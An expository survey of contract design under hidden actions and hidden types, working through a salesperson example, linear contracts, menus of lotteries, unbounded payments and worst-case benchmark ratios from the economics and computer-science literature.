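# Designing a contract for an agent whose type is private: linear contracts, menus and unlimited payments

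## The design problem and what counts as a solution

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can use payments to influence what another, the agent, does. The payments must depend on something both sides can observe. This is usually a result, such as sales or a harvest, because the principal can't see the agent's work. The standard model goes back to papers by Bengt Holmström in 1979 and by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983. Over the past decade, computer scientists have returned to the model, mainly to study how hard it is to compute a good contract and how far a simple contract falls short of the best one.

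The problem is harder when the principal knows neither the agent's effort nor his ability. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, use the example of a company and a salesperson. The company can count the products sold, but it cannot see how hard the salesperson tried. Only he knows about the training or experience from earlier jobs that affects how well his effort converts into sales. Low sales could therefore result from low effort, low ability or bad luck. The company's only instrument is a pay scheme tied to sales, which it must set before it learns anything.

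Economists call the problem moral hazard when a principal, such as the company, cannot observe the agent's action, and adverse selection when she cannot observe his type. The agent's type is the set of private characteristics that determine what each action costs him and which outcomes it makes likely. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes moral hazard as the problem of motivating obedience and adverse selection as the problem of motivating honesty.

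### The model

The agent has one of T possible types, and type θ has probability μ(θ). The agent chooses one of n actions, which leads by chance to one of m outcomes. Each outcome gives the principal a reward, and r is the list of these m rewards. For an agent of type θ, action a has cost c(θ, a), and F(θ, a) lists the probabilities of the m outcomes. The principal knows μ and the costs and probabilities for every type, but she does not know the agent's type. She later sees the outcome but not the action.

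In the general case, which Castiglioni and colleagues study, the agent's type affects both the costs of actions and the probabilities of outcomes. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, let the type affect only the probabilities, so every type faces the same list of action costs but some types get more out of the same actions. This restriction loses less generality than it seems to, because one can pool all the types' costs into a common list and give each type useless dummy actions at the costs that were not originally his. Doing so increases the number of actions, however, and some guarantees weaken as that number grows.

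A contract p is a list of m payments from the principal to the agent, one for each outcome. No payment may be negative, a rule economists call limited liability. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen justify the rule on the grounds that it reflects the unequal roles of the two parties and rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions. One such solution is probably to sell the agent the whole business for a fee and let him keep whatever he makes, but few salespeople could afford the fee.

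Both parties care only about expected amounts of money; in the jargon, they are risk neutral. If an agent of type θ takes action a under contract p, then

- the agent's expected utility is F(θ, a)·p − c(θ, a);
- the principal's expected utility is F(θ, a)·(r − p).

The dot denotes the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the amount attached to it. Adding the two utilities cancels the payments and leaves F(θ, a)·r − c(θ, a), the expected reward minus the cost. Dütting and colleagues compare this sum to a pie. A contract determines how the two parties divide the pie, but it also affects the pie's size by influencing which action the agent picks.

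The agent picks the action that is best for him. Write a(θ, p) for that action. A principal who offers the same contract p to everybody then earns, on average over the types,

Σ μ(θ) · F(θ, a(θ, p))·(r − p), summed over all types θ,

and her task is to choose the non-negative list p that makes this as large as possible. The objective is an average, so a good contract may do badly against some types if it does well enough against the others.

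The model assumes that every type has some action that costs him nothing. Since payments cannot be negative, the agent can always secure at least zero by taking that action, so no separate condition is needed to make him willing to take part. The model also assumes that when two actions are equally good for the agent, he takes the one the principal prefers. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang point out that the principal can get as close as she likes to this behaviour by adding an arbitrarily small share of her reward to the contract.

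### A small instance

In a numerical example with two outcomes, a sale is worth 10 to the company and no sale is worth 0. The salesperson can shirk, which costs him nothing and produces a sale with probability 0.2, or work, which produces one with probability 0.8. Working costs 1.2 for a low-cost type and 3.6 for a high-cost type, and the company thinks the two types are equally likely. The types differ only in cost, to keep the arithmetic short.

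The company gains nothing by paying for a failed sale. If a contract pays something for failure and more for success, the company can subtract the failure payment from both amounts. This doesn't change whether the salesperson prefers to work or shirk, and it saves the company that amount whether or not he makes the sale. If a contract pays more for failure than for success, nobody works, and the company would do better to pay nothing. A single contract can therefore be described by one number, the payment s for a sale. Working brings the salesperson 0.8s minus his cost and shirking brings him 0.2s, so he works when 0.6s is at least his cost. The low-cost type works only if s is at least 2, and the high-cost type only if s is at least 6.

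At exactly s = 2, the low-cost type gets 0.4 either way, so he is indifferent and works under the tie-breaking convention. Without the convention, the company could pay 2.01 to make him strictly prefer working, which would raise its expected payment by 0.008.

### The order of moves

So far the principal has offered everyone the same contract. She can also offer a menu of contracts and let the agent choose, as a company might offer its sales staff several pay schemes. The menu is deterministic if each entry is an ordinary contract, and it is a menu of lotteries if the entries are probability distributions over contracts. Choosing an entry amounts to reporting a type, because the principal can label each entry with the type she means it for.

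| Step | Single contract | Deterministic menu | Menu of lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The principal commits to | one contract | one contract per type | one distribution over contracts per type |
| 2. The agent, who knows his type, | reports nothing | reports a type, truly or falsely | reports a type, truly or falsely |
| 3. The principal | applies the contract | applies the contract for the reported type | draws a contract from the distribution for the reported type and shows it to the agent |
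| 4. The agent | takes his best action under that contract | takes his best action under that contract | takes his best action under that contract |
| 5. An outcome occurs and the principal | pays what the contract lists for it | pays what the contract lists for it | pays what the contract lists for it |

In a menu of lotteries, the agent sees the drawn contract before he acts, so he can work under one contract and shirk under another. If a risk-neutral agent had to act before the draw, he would care only about the average payment for each outcome, and the lottery would be worth the same to both sides as an ordinary contract that paid those averages.

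An offer is incentive compatible if each type does best by reporting truthfully and taking the intended action. To put this in symbols, let U(θ, p) be the most that type θ can get from contract p, that is, the largest value of F(θ, a)·p − c(θ, a) over all his actions. A deterministic menu that assigns contract p(θ) to type θ is incentive compatible when

U(θ, p(θ)) ≥ U(θ, p(θ′)) for every pair of types θ and θ′.

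For a menu of lotteries, the same inequality has to hold on average over the draw. The right-hand side contains the agent's best action after a lie, which may differ from the action the principal intended for the type he reports. In the salesperson example, suppose the company pays 2 per sale to anyone who reports low costs and nothing to anyone who reports high costs. The high-cost type would never work for 2. But he would still report low costs and shirk, because he would make a sale one time in five anyway and so expect 0.4 instead of nothing.

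The other tempting menu, which pays each type just enough to make him work, also fails. Suppose the company offers 2 per sale to the low-cost type and 6 to the high-cost type. The low-cost type can ask for 6 and earn 0.8 × 6 − 1.2 = 3.6, instead of the 0.4 he would earn by reporting his type honestly. Both types therefore take the 6, and the company makes 3.2 whichever type it faces.

The revelation principle is the theorem that no procedure, such as an interview or several rounds of messages that affect pay, can beat an incentive-compatible offer in which the agent merely states his type. Myerson's proof is short. It starts with any procedure and the agent's best way of playing it, including any lies and disobedience. It replaces that procedure with one in which the agent states his type, and the principal sends the messages he would have sent and recommends the action he would have taken.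 If the agent could gain by lying or disobeying in the new procedure, he could have gained by changing his behaviour in the original, where he was already doing his best. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version to Allan Gibbard in 1973, and several economists extended it independently at the end of that decade. The version that matters for contracts is Myerson's from 1982, which handles hidden types and hidden actions together. Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, summarise it as the result that the principal's best incentive-compatible direct mechanism is also optimal among all communication mechanisms. Myerson's model gave the principal finitely many options, whereas a principal who writes contracts has infinitely many payment lists to choose from. Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, note that the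 principle still holds in this case. Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Menus in Contract Design*, conclude that a principal in this model never needs to consider an offer more general than a menu of lotteries.

### Five benchmarks

Whether an offer is any good depends on what one compares it with. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang line up five quantities, each at least as large as the one before:

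1. **Best linear contract.** The principal pays every type the same fixed share α of her reward, with α between 0 and 1, and nothing else. A salesperson's commission is the everyday case.
2. **Best single contract.** She offers every type the same contract, but may set each of its m payments freely.
3. **Best menu.** She offers an incentive-compatible deterministic menu.
4. **Type-aware.** She sees the type, though still not the action, and gives each type the contract that suits her best.
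5. **Welfare.** She sees both. For each type she picks the action with the largest expected reward minus cost, and pays the agent exactly that cost.

The ordering is easy to prove. A linear contract is one kind of single contract. A single contract is a menu with the same entry for every type, so the agent can't gain by lying about his type. A type-aware principal could give each type its contract from the best menu, since she already knows the type and needs no honesty condition. No principal can earn more than the welfare, because the two parties' utilities add up to reward minus cost and the agent never accepts a utility below zero.

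Menus of lotteries are not on the 2020 list, but they fit between its third and fourth places. They do at least as well as deterministic menus, which are a special case. They cannot beat the type-aware benchmark, because for any one type, averaging over several contracts never gives the principal more than the best contract for that type.

For the salesperson, the top two benchmarks need only the thresholds found above.

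| | Low-cost type | High-cost type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward minus cost if he works | 6.8 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Smallest payment per sale that makes him work | 2 | 6 | |
| Principal's utility at that payment | 6.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Agent's utility at that payment | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Welfare is 5.6. Working is the better action for both types, because it raises the expected reward by 6 and costs at most 3.6. The type-aware value is 4.8. The company gains by making even the high-cost type work, since it earns 3.2 from him that way and would earn only 2 by paying him nothing and letting him shirk.

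The gap of 0.8 between the two values is money the salesperson keeps, and it does not depend on the company's ignorance of his type. Both types work, so the total surplus is as large as it can be. The salesperson keeps part of it because he would still make a sale one time in five if he shirked. Any payment per sale large enough to make him work would therefore also give him some expected pay for shirking. The company has to leave him at least that much, which is 0.2 × 2 for the low-cost type and 0.2 × 6 for the high-cost type. If shirking never produced a sale, the company could pay the low-cost type 1.5 per sale, or 1.2 in expectation, which would just cover his cost.

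The loss arises only when the salesperson's action is hidden and limited liability puts a floor under payments. If the company could fine him for failure, it would offer the low-cost type 1.6 for a sale and charge him 0.4 for a missed one. The difference between success and failure would still be 2, so he would still work, but his expected pay would be 1.2, and a shirker's would be zero. For the high-cost type, a payment of 4.8 and a fine of 1.2 would work the same way.

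A loss of this kind can be large enough to stop a project. In an example from Myerson's lecture, a manager needs 100 of other people's capital for a venture that returns 240 if it succeeds. If he manages honestly, it succeeds half the time, for an expected gain of 20. If he abuses his position, it succeeds a quarter of the time and he gets private benefits worth 30. To keep a manager with no assets honest, the investors must promise him 120 on success, or 60 in expectation. That leaves them an expected 60, which is 40 less than they put in. If he can put up his own assets to forfeit on failure, the expected gain they must leave him falls by the value of those assets, reaching zero at 60.

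Any shortfall from 4.8 arises because the company doesn't know the agent's type. The best commission here, a share of 20 per cent, brings in 4.0. The shortfall can be stated as a difference, 0.8, or as a ratio, 4.8 to 4.0, and results about contracts come in both forms. The choice of benchmark also matters. Welfare is the easiest of the five to compute and the hardest to reach, so a contract can look poor against it and still be the best the principal could have offered.

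### A floor and no ceiling

The contract space in this problem is unbounded, meaning that a payment can be any finite number from zero upwards. The payment for an outcome can therefore exceed the reward from it, in which case the principal loses money whenever that outcome occurs.

Many papers on contracts do cap payments. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026), which also has an agent with a hidden type, restricts every payment to the range from 0 to 1. In *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a contract H-bounded if none of its payments exceeds H. They scale the principal's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and take H = 1 as the standard ceiling, so no payment can exceed the largest possible reward. They prove that contracts under this ceiling cannot guarantee any constant fraction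 of what unrestricted contracts achieve, even when there is only one type and the principal knows it.

A variation on the salesperson example shows how a company can benefit from offering a large payment. Suppose that one in eighty of a working salesperson's sales brings a letter of thanks from the customer, and that a shirker never gets such a letter. A worker then gets a letter with probability 0.01. If the company knows that it faces the low-cost type, it can pay him 120 for a sale with a letter and nothing otherwise. His expected pay is 1.2, exactly his cost, and a shirker gets nothing. The company keeps 6.8, up from 6.4. The payment is twelve times what the sale is worth, but the company almost never has to make it. If payments were capped at 10, the payment for a letter would cover only 0.1 of the 1.2 he needs. The company would have to pay for ordinary sales again, which a shirker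 sometimes makes too, and most of the 0.4 gain would go back to the salesperson.

The example depends on the salesperson being risk neutral. He accepts a job that pays 120 one month in a hundred and nothing in the others because the average pay is enough, but a real salesperson might well refuse it. The example depends equally on the company being sure of the 0.01 probability. If the true probability were half that, the same contract would give him an expected 0.6 for work that costs him 1.2, and he would shirk.

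The principal cannot earn more than welfare, however much she promises to pay. But when payments are unlimited, a best offer may not exist, because her utility may keep rising towards a limit as some payment grows, without ever reaching it. The target is therefore the supremum, the least upper bound on what incentive-compatible offers can earn her on average over the types. An offer that attains the supremum is optimal. If none does, a solution is an offer within ε of the supremum, for any positive ε the principal chooses.

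## What classic contract theory says about hidden actions and hidden types

Economists understood hidden actions and hidden types separately well before they understood them together. If the principal knows the agent's type and only the action is hidden, linear programming finds the best contract. If she observes the action and only the type is hidden, a short calculation shows how much surplus each type keeps. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole combined the two problems in 1986, under convenient assumptions that make a menu of linear contracts optimal. Much of that simplicity is lost with limited liability and arbitrary outcome distributions, but a designer still uses most of the same steps.

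### Hidden actions: the cheapest contract for each action

Suppose first that the principal knows the agent's type, so each action a has a known cost c(a) and known outcome probabilities F(a). In Grossman and Hart's 1983 method, the principal finds, for each action, the contract that gets the agent to take it for the smallest expected payment. She then picks the action whose expected reward exceeds that payment by the most.

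With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, the first step is a linear program, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all linear in the unknown payments. For action a, it is to

minimise F(a)·p over non-negative p, subject to F(a)·p − c(a) ≥ F(b)·p − c(b) for every other action b.

The principal solves one of these programs for each of the n actions. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which the outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

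| Action | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected reward | Smallest expected payment | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Action 3 costs the agent 1 more than action 2 and shifts a probability of 1/3 from the middle outcome to the best one. He will therefore choose action 3 over action 2 only if the best outcome pays at least 3 more than the middle one. The cheapest such contract pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise, for an expected payment of 2.5. The agent keeps 0.5 after his costs, because he could earn that much from action 2 under the same contract. Inducing action 2 would be cheaper, since paying 2 for the best outcome just covers its cost in expectation, but the principal does better with action 3.

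The program has no solution for some actions. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that this happens exactly when some random mixture of the other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. Allowing unlimited payments doesn't help, because under any list of payments the agent's expected pay is the same for the mixture as for the action.

In the example, the principal pays only for the outcome that most strongly indicates the desired action. The best outcome is 5/3 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2, while the middle outcome is only a third as likely. Holmström's 1979 paper generalized this idea to risk-averse agents. His informativeness principle holds that an extra signal is worth including in the contract if and only if it carries information about the action that the existing signals do not. The customer's letter of thanks in the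 earlier example is such a signal, since only a salesperson who works gets one. Tying pay to a coin toss would add risk but no information. Dütting and colleagues note that an optimal contract may pay less for a better outcome if that outcome is weaker evidence of the desired action.

The two-step method also works with several types, but it requires much more computation. The constraints become linear only after the principal fixes an intended action for every type, so she has to solve one program for each way of assigning actions to types. With 5 actions and 10 types, that is nearly ten million programs.

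### Selling the project

Limited liability makes the known-type problem interesting. Without it, the principal can give the agent the entire reward and charge a fixed fee k, so the contract is p = r − k. An agent who takes action a then earns F(a)·r − c(a) − k. The fee doesn't depend on his action, so he chooses the action that maximizes expected reward minus cost. If k equals that maximum, he breaks even and the principal collects the whole welfare.

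In the salesperson example, the low-cost type would pay 6.8 for the right to keep the 10 from a sale. If he works, he expects 8 in revenue, which exactly covers the fee and the 1.2 cost of his effort. If he shirks, he expects to lose 4.8. A risk-averse salesperson would demand a lower fee in return for bearing the risk, which is why much of the classic literature on hidden actions studies the tradeoff between incentives and insurance.

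The company also has to know the salesperson's cost. The business is worth only 4.4 to the high-cost type, so he would refuse a fee of 6.8, while a fee of 4.4 would leave the low-cost type with 2.4. Holmström (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, distinguishes moral hazard from adverse selection by whether the parties have the same information when they sign. If the salesperson learned his cost only after signing, he would accept a fee of 5.6, the average value of the business over the two types. The company could charge this fee only if he could not walk away after learning that his cost was high.

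### Hidden types: information rent and virtual cost

Now suppose the principal sees what the agent does but not what it costs him. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, analysed a regulator in this position, who sets prices and subsidies as functions of the costs a monopolist reports. The main step is easier to follow with a buyer who orders goods from a supplier. The supplier's cost per unit is β, which only he knows. Let G(β) be the probability that his cost is β or less, and g(β) the density. The buyer asks the supplier to report β, then orders q(β) units and pays t(β). An honest supplier earns a profit of U(β) = t(β) − β·q(β).

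A supplier with cost β could claim a slightly higher cost, β + d. He would receive the payment meant for that type and make that type's quantity for d less per unit, so he would earn U(β + d) + d·q(β + d). Honesty requires U(β) to be at least this much. The opposite lie, by the higher-cost supplier, requires U(β + d) to be at least U(β) − d·q(β). As d shrinks, the two bounds close in on each other, and the rent has to fall at the rate q(β) as cost rises. If the least efficient type, with cost β̄, just breaks even, then

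U(β) = ∫ q(z) dz, with z running from β to β̄.

The two bounds are compatible only if the quantity ordered, q, never rises with the supplier's cost. The profit a supplier keeps because only it knows its cost is called the information rent. This rent depends on how much the buyer orders from less efficient types, since a supplier could take those orders by overstating its cost.

An extra unit ordered from type z raises the rent of every more efficient type, and those types have total probability G(z). Averaging over all types, the buyer's expected payment is the average of

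q(β) · [β + G(β)/g(β)].

The expression in brackets is the virtual cost. The buyer should order as if she knew the supplier's cost to be this larger number. She orders the efficient quantity from the most efficient type, for whom G is zero, and less than that from every other type. If the resulting orders rise with cost over some range, the honesty condition fails there, and she has to order the same amount from every type in an interval. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987) call this bunching in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, and note that standard restrictions on the distribution rule it out.

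With two types, the formula has an odds ratio in place of G/g. The virtual cost of getting the high-cost salesperson to work is his own cost of 3.6 plus the cost difference of 2.4 times the odds of facing the low-cost type, which are 1 here. The total is 6, exactly what his work adds to the expected reward, so the company is indifferent between two policies. It can pay 3.6 to anyone who works, or pay 1.2 and do without the high-cost type's effort. Either way it earns 4.4 on average. If it thought the low-cost type even slightly more likely, it would strictly prefer to pay 1.2. It could also earn 4.4 by selling the business for that amount, which doesn't require it to see the action.

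These calculations assume that the buyer learns about β only from the report. Caillaud and colleagues describe a regulator who sometimes audits the firm and gets a noisy measurement of its true cost. She pays a bonus if the measurement is close to the report and charges a penalty if it isn't, with the two set so that an honest firm expects to break even. By making the bonus and penalty enormous and the audits rare, she can get as close as she likes to what full information would give her. The scheme relies on penalties, because if payments couldn't fall below zero, an honest firm would keep the bonuses with no penalties to offset them.

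### Both hidden: Laffont and Tirole's menu

*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) studies a firm that knows how efficient it is and chooses how hard to work at cutting costs. The regulator sees only the final cost. According to Caillaud and colleagues, the regulator in the original model maximises social welfare and treats public money as costly to raise. A buyer who just wants to minimise her expected spending faces a problem with the same structure but simpler algebra.

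Suppose the observed cost of a project is C = β − e + noise, where β is the supplier's innate cost, e is his effort, and the noise averages zero whatever β and e are. Effort costs him e²/2. The buyer believes β is uniformly distributed between 1 and 1.5. She reimburses the observed cost and adds a net payment, which may be negative.

If she knew β, she would want e = 1, since a further unit of effort saves 1 and costs the supplier e at the margin. She doesn't know it, so the supplier earns a rent. Leave the noise aside for a moment. A supplier who claims a cost d above his own can reach the target meant for that type with d less effort. The argument about quantities then goes through with effort in the place of quantity, and U(β) falls at the rate e(β). For the uniform distribution, G/g is β − 1. The buyer's expected outlay is therefore the average over types of

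β − e + e²/2 + (β − 1)·e.

The first two terms are the expected cost she reimburses, the third compensates the supplier for his effort, and the last is the rent. Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives −1 + e + (β − 1) = 0, or

e(β) = 1 − (β − 1).

The most efficient supplier should exert effort 1, as under full information, and the least efficient should exert 0.5.

The buyer can't order effort directly, but she can offer a menu of affine contracts, each with a net payment of A − b·C. Under such a contract the supplier bears the share b of every extra unit of cost. He chooses e to make −b(β − e) − e²/2 as large as possible, which means e = b whatever his innate cost. To get the right effort from type β, she needs the slope b = 2 − β, so the slopes run from 1 down to 0.5. The fixed part that goes with slope b is

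A(b) = 2b − b² − 1/8.

Type β earns A(b) − bβ + b²/2 on the line with slope b. This simplifies to (2 − β)b − b²/2 − 1/8, which is largest at b = 2 − β, so each type picks the right line. The calculation covers every combination of lying and slacking because the supplier can choose any line and then any effort.

| Innate cost | Slope and effort | Fixed part | Expected observed cost | Supplier's rent | Buyer's expected outlay |
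|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.8125 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.9375 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 0 | 1.125 |

Adding a constant to all the costs, so that no expected cost is zero, would leave the slopes unchanged. The first row is a fixed-price contract, under which the supplier bears all of any overrun. In the last row, the supplier and the buyer split any overrun equally.

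The menu uses straight lines to deal with the noise. If the buyer saw β − e exactly, she could name a target cost for each type and refuse to pay for anything else. With noise, even an obedient supplier would miss the target. Under an affine contract, a risk-neutral supplier cares only about the expected cost, so the noise doesn't affect the supplier's choices, whatever its distribution. Caillaud and colleagues show that this works if each line touches the supplier's indifference surface at the intended point and never crosses it. In this example, the net payment is a convex function of the target cost, and the menu consists of the tangents to that curve. The tangents lie below the curve, so replacing it with them gives the supplier no new way to gain by lying, and the buyer does as well as she would without noise.

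Under the full menu, her outlay averages 0.958. It would be 0.75 if she knew β, 1 under a single fixed price that every type accepts, and 1.25 if she reimbursed all costs and got no effort. A single affine contract with slope 0.75 brings it to 0.969, only about 0.01 more than the full menu. Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, study how well simple contracts perform more generally, measuring savings relative to full reimbursement. By that measure, for these parameters, the fixed price achieves 86 per cent of the full menu's saving and the single line 96 per cent. Over a family of distributions that includes the uniform, offering a choice between one cost-sharing line and full reimbursement always achieves at least 73 per cent. Offering a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement achieves less than 20 per cent in one case where costs vary widely and high costs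 are likely.

### What the straight lines need

The derivation assumes that the supplier is risk neutral, the noise is additive, and net payments can be positive or negative. A designer has to check all three assumptions. Only risk neutrality carries over to the model with limited liability and arbitrary outcome distributions.

The net payment under the fixed-price contract is 0.875 − C, so a supplier whose observed cost C exceeds 0.875 owes the buyer money. The buyer could set negative payments to zero, but then the supplier would no longer bear the cost of bad results, and his effort would change. If costs have an upper limit, she could instead raise the fixed part until no payment is negative, but every type of supplier would keep the increase. Either change makes the menu suboptimal, or at least invalidates the proof that it is optimal.

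Additive noise matters because, with it, effort changes only the expected cost. In the general model, an action can alter the shape of the outcome distribution, and a contract that pays for outcomes that are informative about the action, like the letter of thanks, can do better than any linear contract. The general model also has no natural ordering of types. One type may be good at producing sales and another at producing letters, in which case the rent can't be added up along a single scale from efficient to inefficient. Gabriel Carroll's later defence of linear contracts, that they are robust when the principal doesn't know all the agent's actions, rests on different assumptions.

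### Solving the two problems one after the other

Myerson's 1982 paper covers the general case in principle. As Gan and colleagues restate it, his solution is a single linear program when the types, the agent's actions and the principal's options are all finite. The unknowns are the probabilities with which the principal picks each option and recommends each action, given each reported type. The honesty constraints are linear even though they involve the agent's best action after a lie, because one can compute the value of that action beforehand for each option and true type.

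The difficulty with contracts is the number of options. With 10 outcomes and 10 possible payments for each, there are ten billion contracts. If payments have no upper limit, there is also no obvious maximum for a grid of payments to consider.

A more economical approach would be to solve the hidden-action problem first and feed the result into the hidden-type problem. Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels (2024), in *Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, call this decoupling, and they provide tests of when it is valid and an algorithm that computes the decoupled solution. A two-author version under the same title, by Chade and Swinkels (2021), sets out the procedure for a risk-averse agent with a continuum of types and effort levels:

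1. For each type, effort and level of utility, find the cheapest contract that delivers them, as though the type were known.
2. Treat the resulting cost as the cost function in a pure hidden-type problem, and solve for the effort and utility of each type.
3. Give each type the contract from step 1 that belongs to his effort and utility.

The procedure can fail when the agent lies about his type and then chooses an effort that the principal intended for no type, which economists call a double deviation. Steps 1 and 2 guard against lying and disobedience separately, but not against the two together.

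The salesperson example shows the failure. In step 2, the company finds it best to have only the low-cost type work, for 2 per sale, and to pay the high-cost type nothing. If both types report truthfully, this brings in 4.2, the average of 6.4 and 2. But as shown earlier, the high-cost type lies and shirks under this menu, which lowers the company's average to 4.0. The company misses this in step 2 because it considers only the possibility that he lies and then works, which wouldn't benefit him.

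Chade and Swinkels show that the decoupled menu is safe if recommended effort rises fast enough with ability that abler agents have a higher marginal cost of effort. Since an agent works until his marginal cost equals his marginal reward, abler agents must then face stronger incentives. In Laffont and Tirole's menu, for example, the slopes rise from 0.5 to 1 as innate cost falls, and Chade and Swinkels include that model among those where decoupling works. When the cumulative distribution of the signal is linear in effort, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The principal can then impose it as a constraint in step 2, though some ranges of types will get the same marginal incentive. Where decoupling works, she also gains nothing by randomising.

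These results do not transfer directly to the problem with limited liability. Chade and Swinkels assume a risk-averse agent who is protected by an outside option, with no minimum on individual payments. They also assume bounded likelihood ratios, which avoids the problem James Mirrlees found, in which extreme payments can mean that no optimal contract exists.

### Agents who can choose any distribution

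Newer work simplifies the mathematics by giving the agent more freedom. In *Who and How?*, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025) let him choose any probability distribution over outputs, at a cost that depends smoothly on the distribution and on his type. If the principal wants a risk-neutral agent to choose a particular distribution, then for each output that can occur under it, she must pay his marginal cost of making that output more likely, plus a constant that is the same for all outputs. For any other output, she must pay no more than this formula gives. The desired distribution therefore determines the payments for the outputs that can occur under it, except for the constant.

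To handle double deviations, the paper specifies an action for every pair of true and reported types, including pairs where the agent lies. This gives a necessary and sufficient condition for incentive compatibility, where most earlier work had only sufficient ones. As the agent's type rises gradually from a lower value to a higher one, the total direct benefit to him must be greater if he reports truthfully throughout than if he keeps reporting the lower type. The condition holds with or without limited liability.

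The best menu for a risk-neutral agent depends on whether a riskier output distribution with the same mean costs him more or less to produce. If it costs more, each contract names an output target and pays a bonus for reaching it. The agent then hits his target exactly, the principal would notice any shortfall, and all of the agent's rent comes from his hidden type. If it costs less, then under further conditions on costs the agent produces either the lowest or the highest possible output, and each contract consists of a base payment and a bonus for the highest output.

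*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (Liu, 2025) studies a risk-neutral agent with two possible types and limited liability, a setting closer to the problem here. In the model, a contract has a power, meaning how steeply pay rises with the effort an output needs, and a range, the set of outputs for which it gives full incentives. In any optimal menu, the more productive type has the contract with the weakly lower power. This reverses Laffont and Tirole's ordering. In their model, the principal can charge a supplier for a steep contract by lowering the fixed part of the pay. Under limited liability, a steep contract that starts from zero pays at least as much as a flatter one at every output, so both types want it. To offer two contracts of different power, the principal must exclude some high outputs from the less productive type's contract or some low outputs from the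 other one. Otherwise she offers both types the same contract. When the effort an output needs is a convex function of that output, a single contract is optimal exactly when a principal who knew the types would give the less productive one weakly lower power.

Both papers assume that the agent can produce any possible distribution. In the model here, the agent has only n actions, each with a fixed distribution. He cannot adjust the distribution finely, so the marginal-cost formula for payments does not apply.

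### How the two losses combine

*A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) compares a principal who sees everything with one who misses only the agent's type, one who misses only the action, and one who misses both. The loss from missing both can be larger or smaller than the sum of the losses from missing each one alone. There is also no general rule for which of the two separate losses is larger.

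All of this happens in the salesperson example if we change the odds of the two types. The table gives the company's highest average utility when payments can't be negative. For the last row, we only need to consider single contracts, because Gottlieb and Moreira (2021) proved in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* that offering a single contract is optimal when there are only two outcomes.

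| What the company cannot see | Types equally likely | Low-cost type has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6 | 4.64 |
| The action | 4.8 | 3.52 |
| The type | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Either | 4.0 | 3.2 |

If the two types are equally likely, the separate losses of 0.8 and 1.2 add up to 2.0, but the joint loss is only 1.6. A company that doesn't know the type doesn't try to get the high-cost salesperson to work, so it no longer has to leave him the 1.2 needed to motivate him when his effort is hidden. He still gets 0.4 for the sales he makes by luck.

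When the low-cost type is rare, the loss is 1.12 if only the action is hidden, 0.24 if only the type is hidden, and 1.44 if both are, which is more than the sum of the separate losses. The company now pays 6 per sale to get the high-cost type to work, and the low-cost type takes the same contract and keeps 3.6. He would keep 0.4 if only his action were hidden and 2.4 if only his type were.

Chade and Swinkels similarly find that, under mild conditions, hidden actions and hidden types reinforce each other in pushing effort below the efficient level. But when a monopolist sells insurance to customers who differ in riskiness and can also take precautions, the two effects may partly offset each other.

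## Choosing between one contract, a menu and a menu of lotteries

Before working out any payments, a designer has to choose between a single contract, a menu of contracts and a menu of lotteries. The choice depends on how much more the principal can earn by giving the agent options, and on whether the best offer of each kind can be computed in a reasonable time. The best menu of contracts earns at least as much as the best single contract, and the best menu of lotteries earns at least as much as either. With many types, the best menu of lotteries is also the only one of the three that can, in general, be computed in a reasonable time.

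### How far apart the benchmarks can be

Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) worked out how many times larger one benchmark can be than another, in the worst case over all problems with n actions and T types. Their results are growth rates, so a ratio "of order n" is at most a fixed multiple of n in every problem and at least a fixed fraction of n in some. The table assumes that all types face the same list of action costs and are equally likely.

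| Better benchmark | Poorer benchmark | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Type-aware | order n |
| Type-aware | Best deterministic menu | order n log T |
| Best deterministic menu | Best single contract | at least 2, at most order n log T |
| Best single contract | Best linear contract | order n log T |

The ratio between welfare and the best linear contract is also of order n log T, so the gaps in the table don't multiply. If one gap reaches n log T in some problem, the others are at most constant in that problem. The number of outcomes hardly matters, since five are enough to produce all the worst cases.

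The assumption about costs matters more. If costs can differ by type, as they can in the model here, n log T becomes nT. Going from 10 types to 100 doubles log T but multiplies nT by ten. Uneven probabilities have a similar effect, because representing a likely type by several identical copies increases T.

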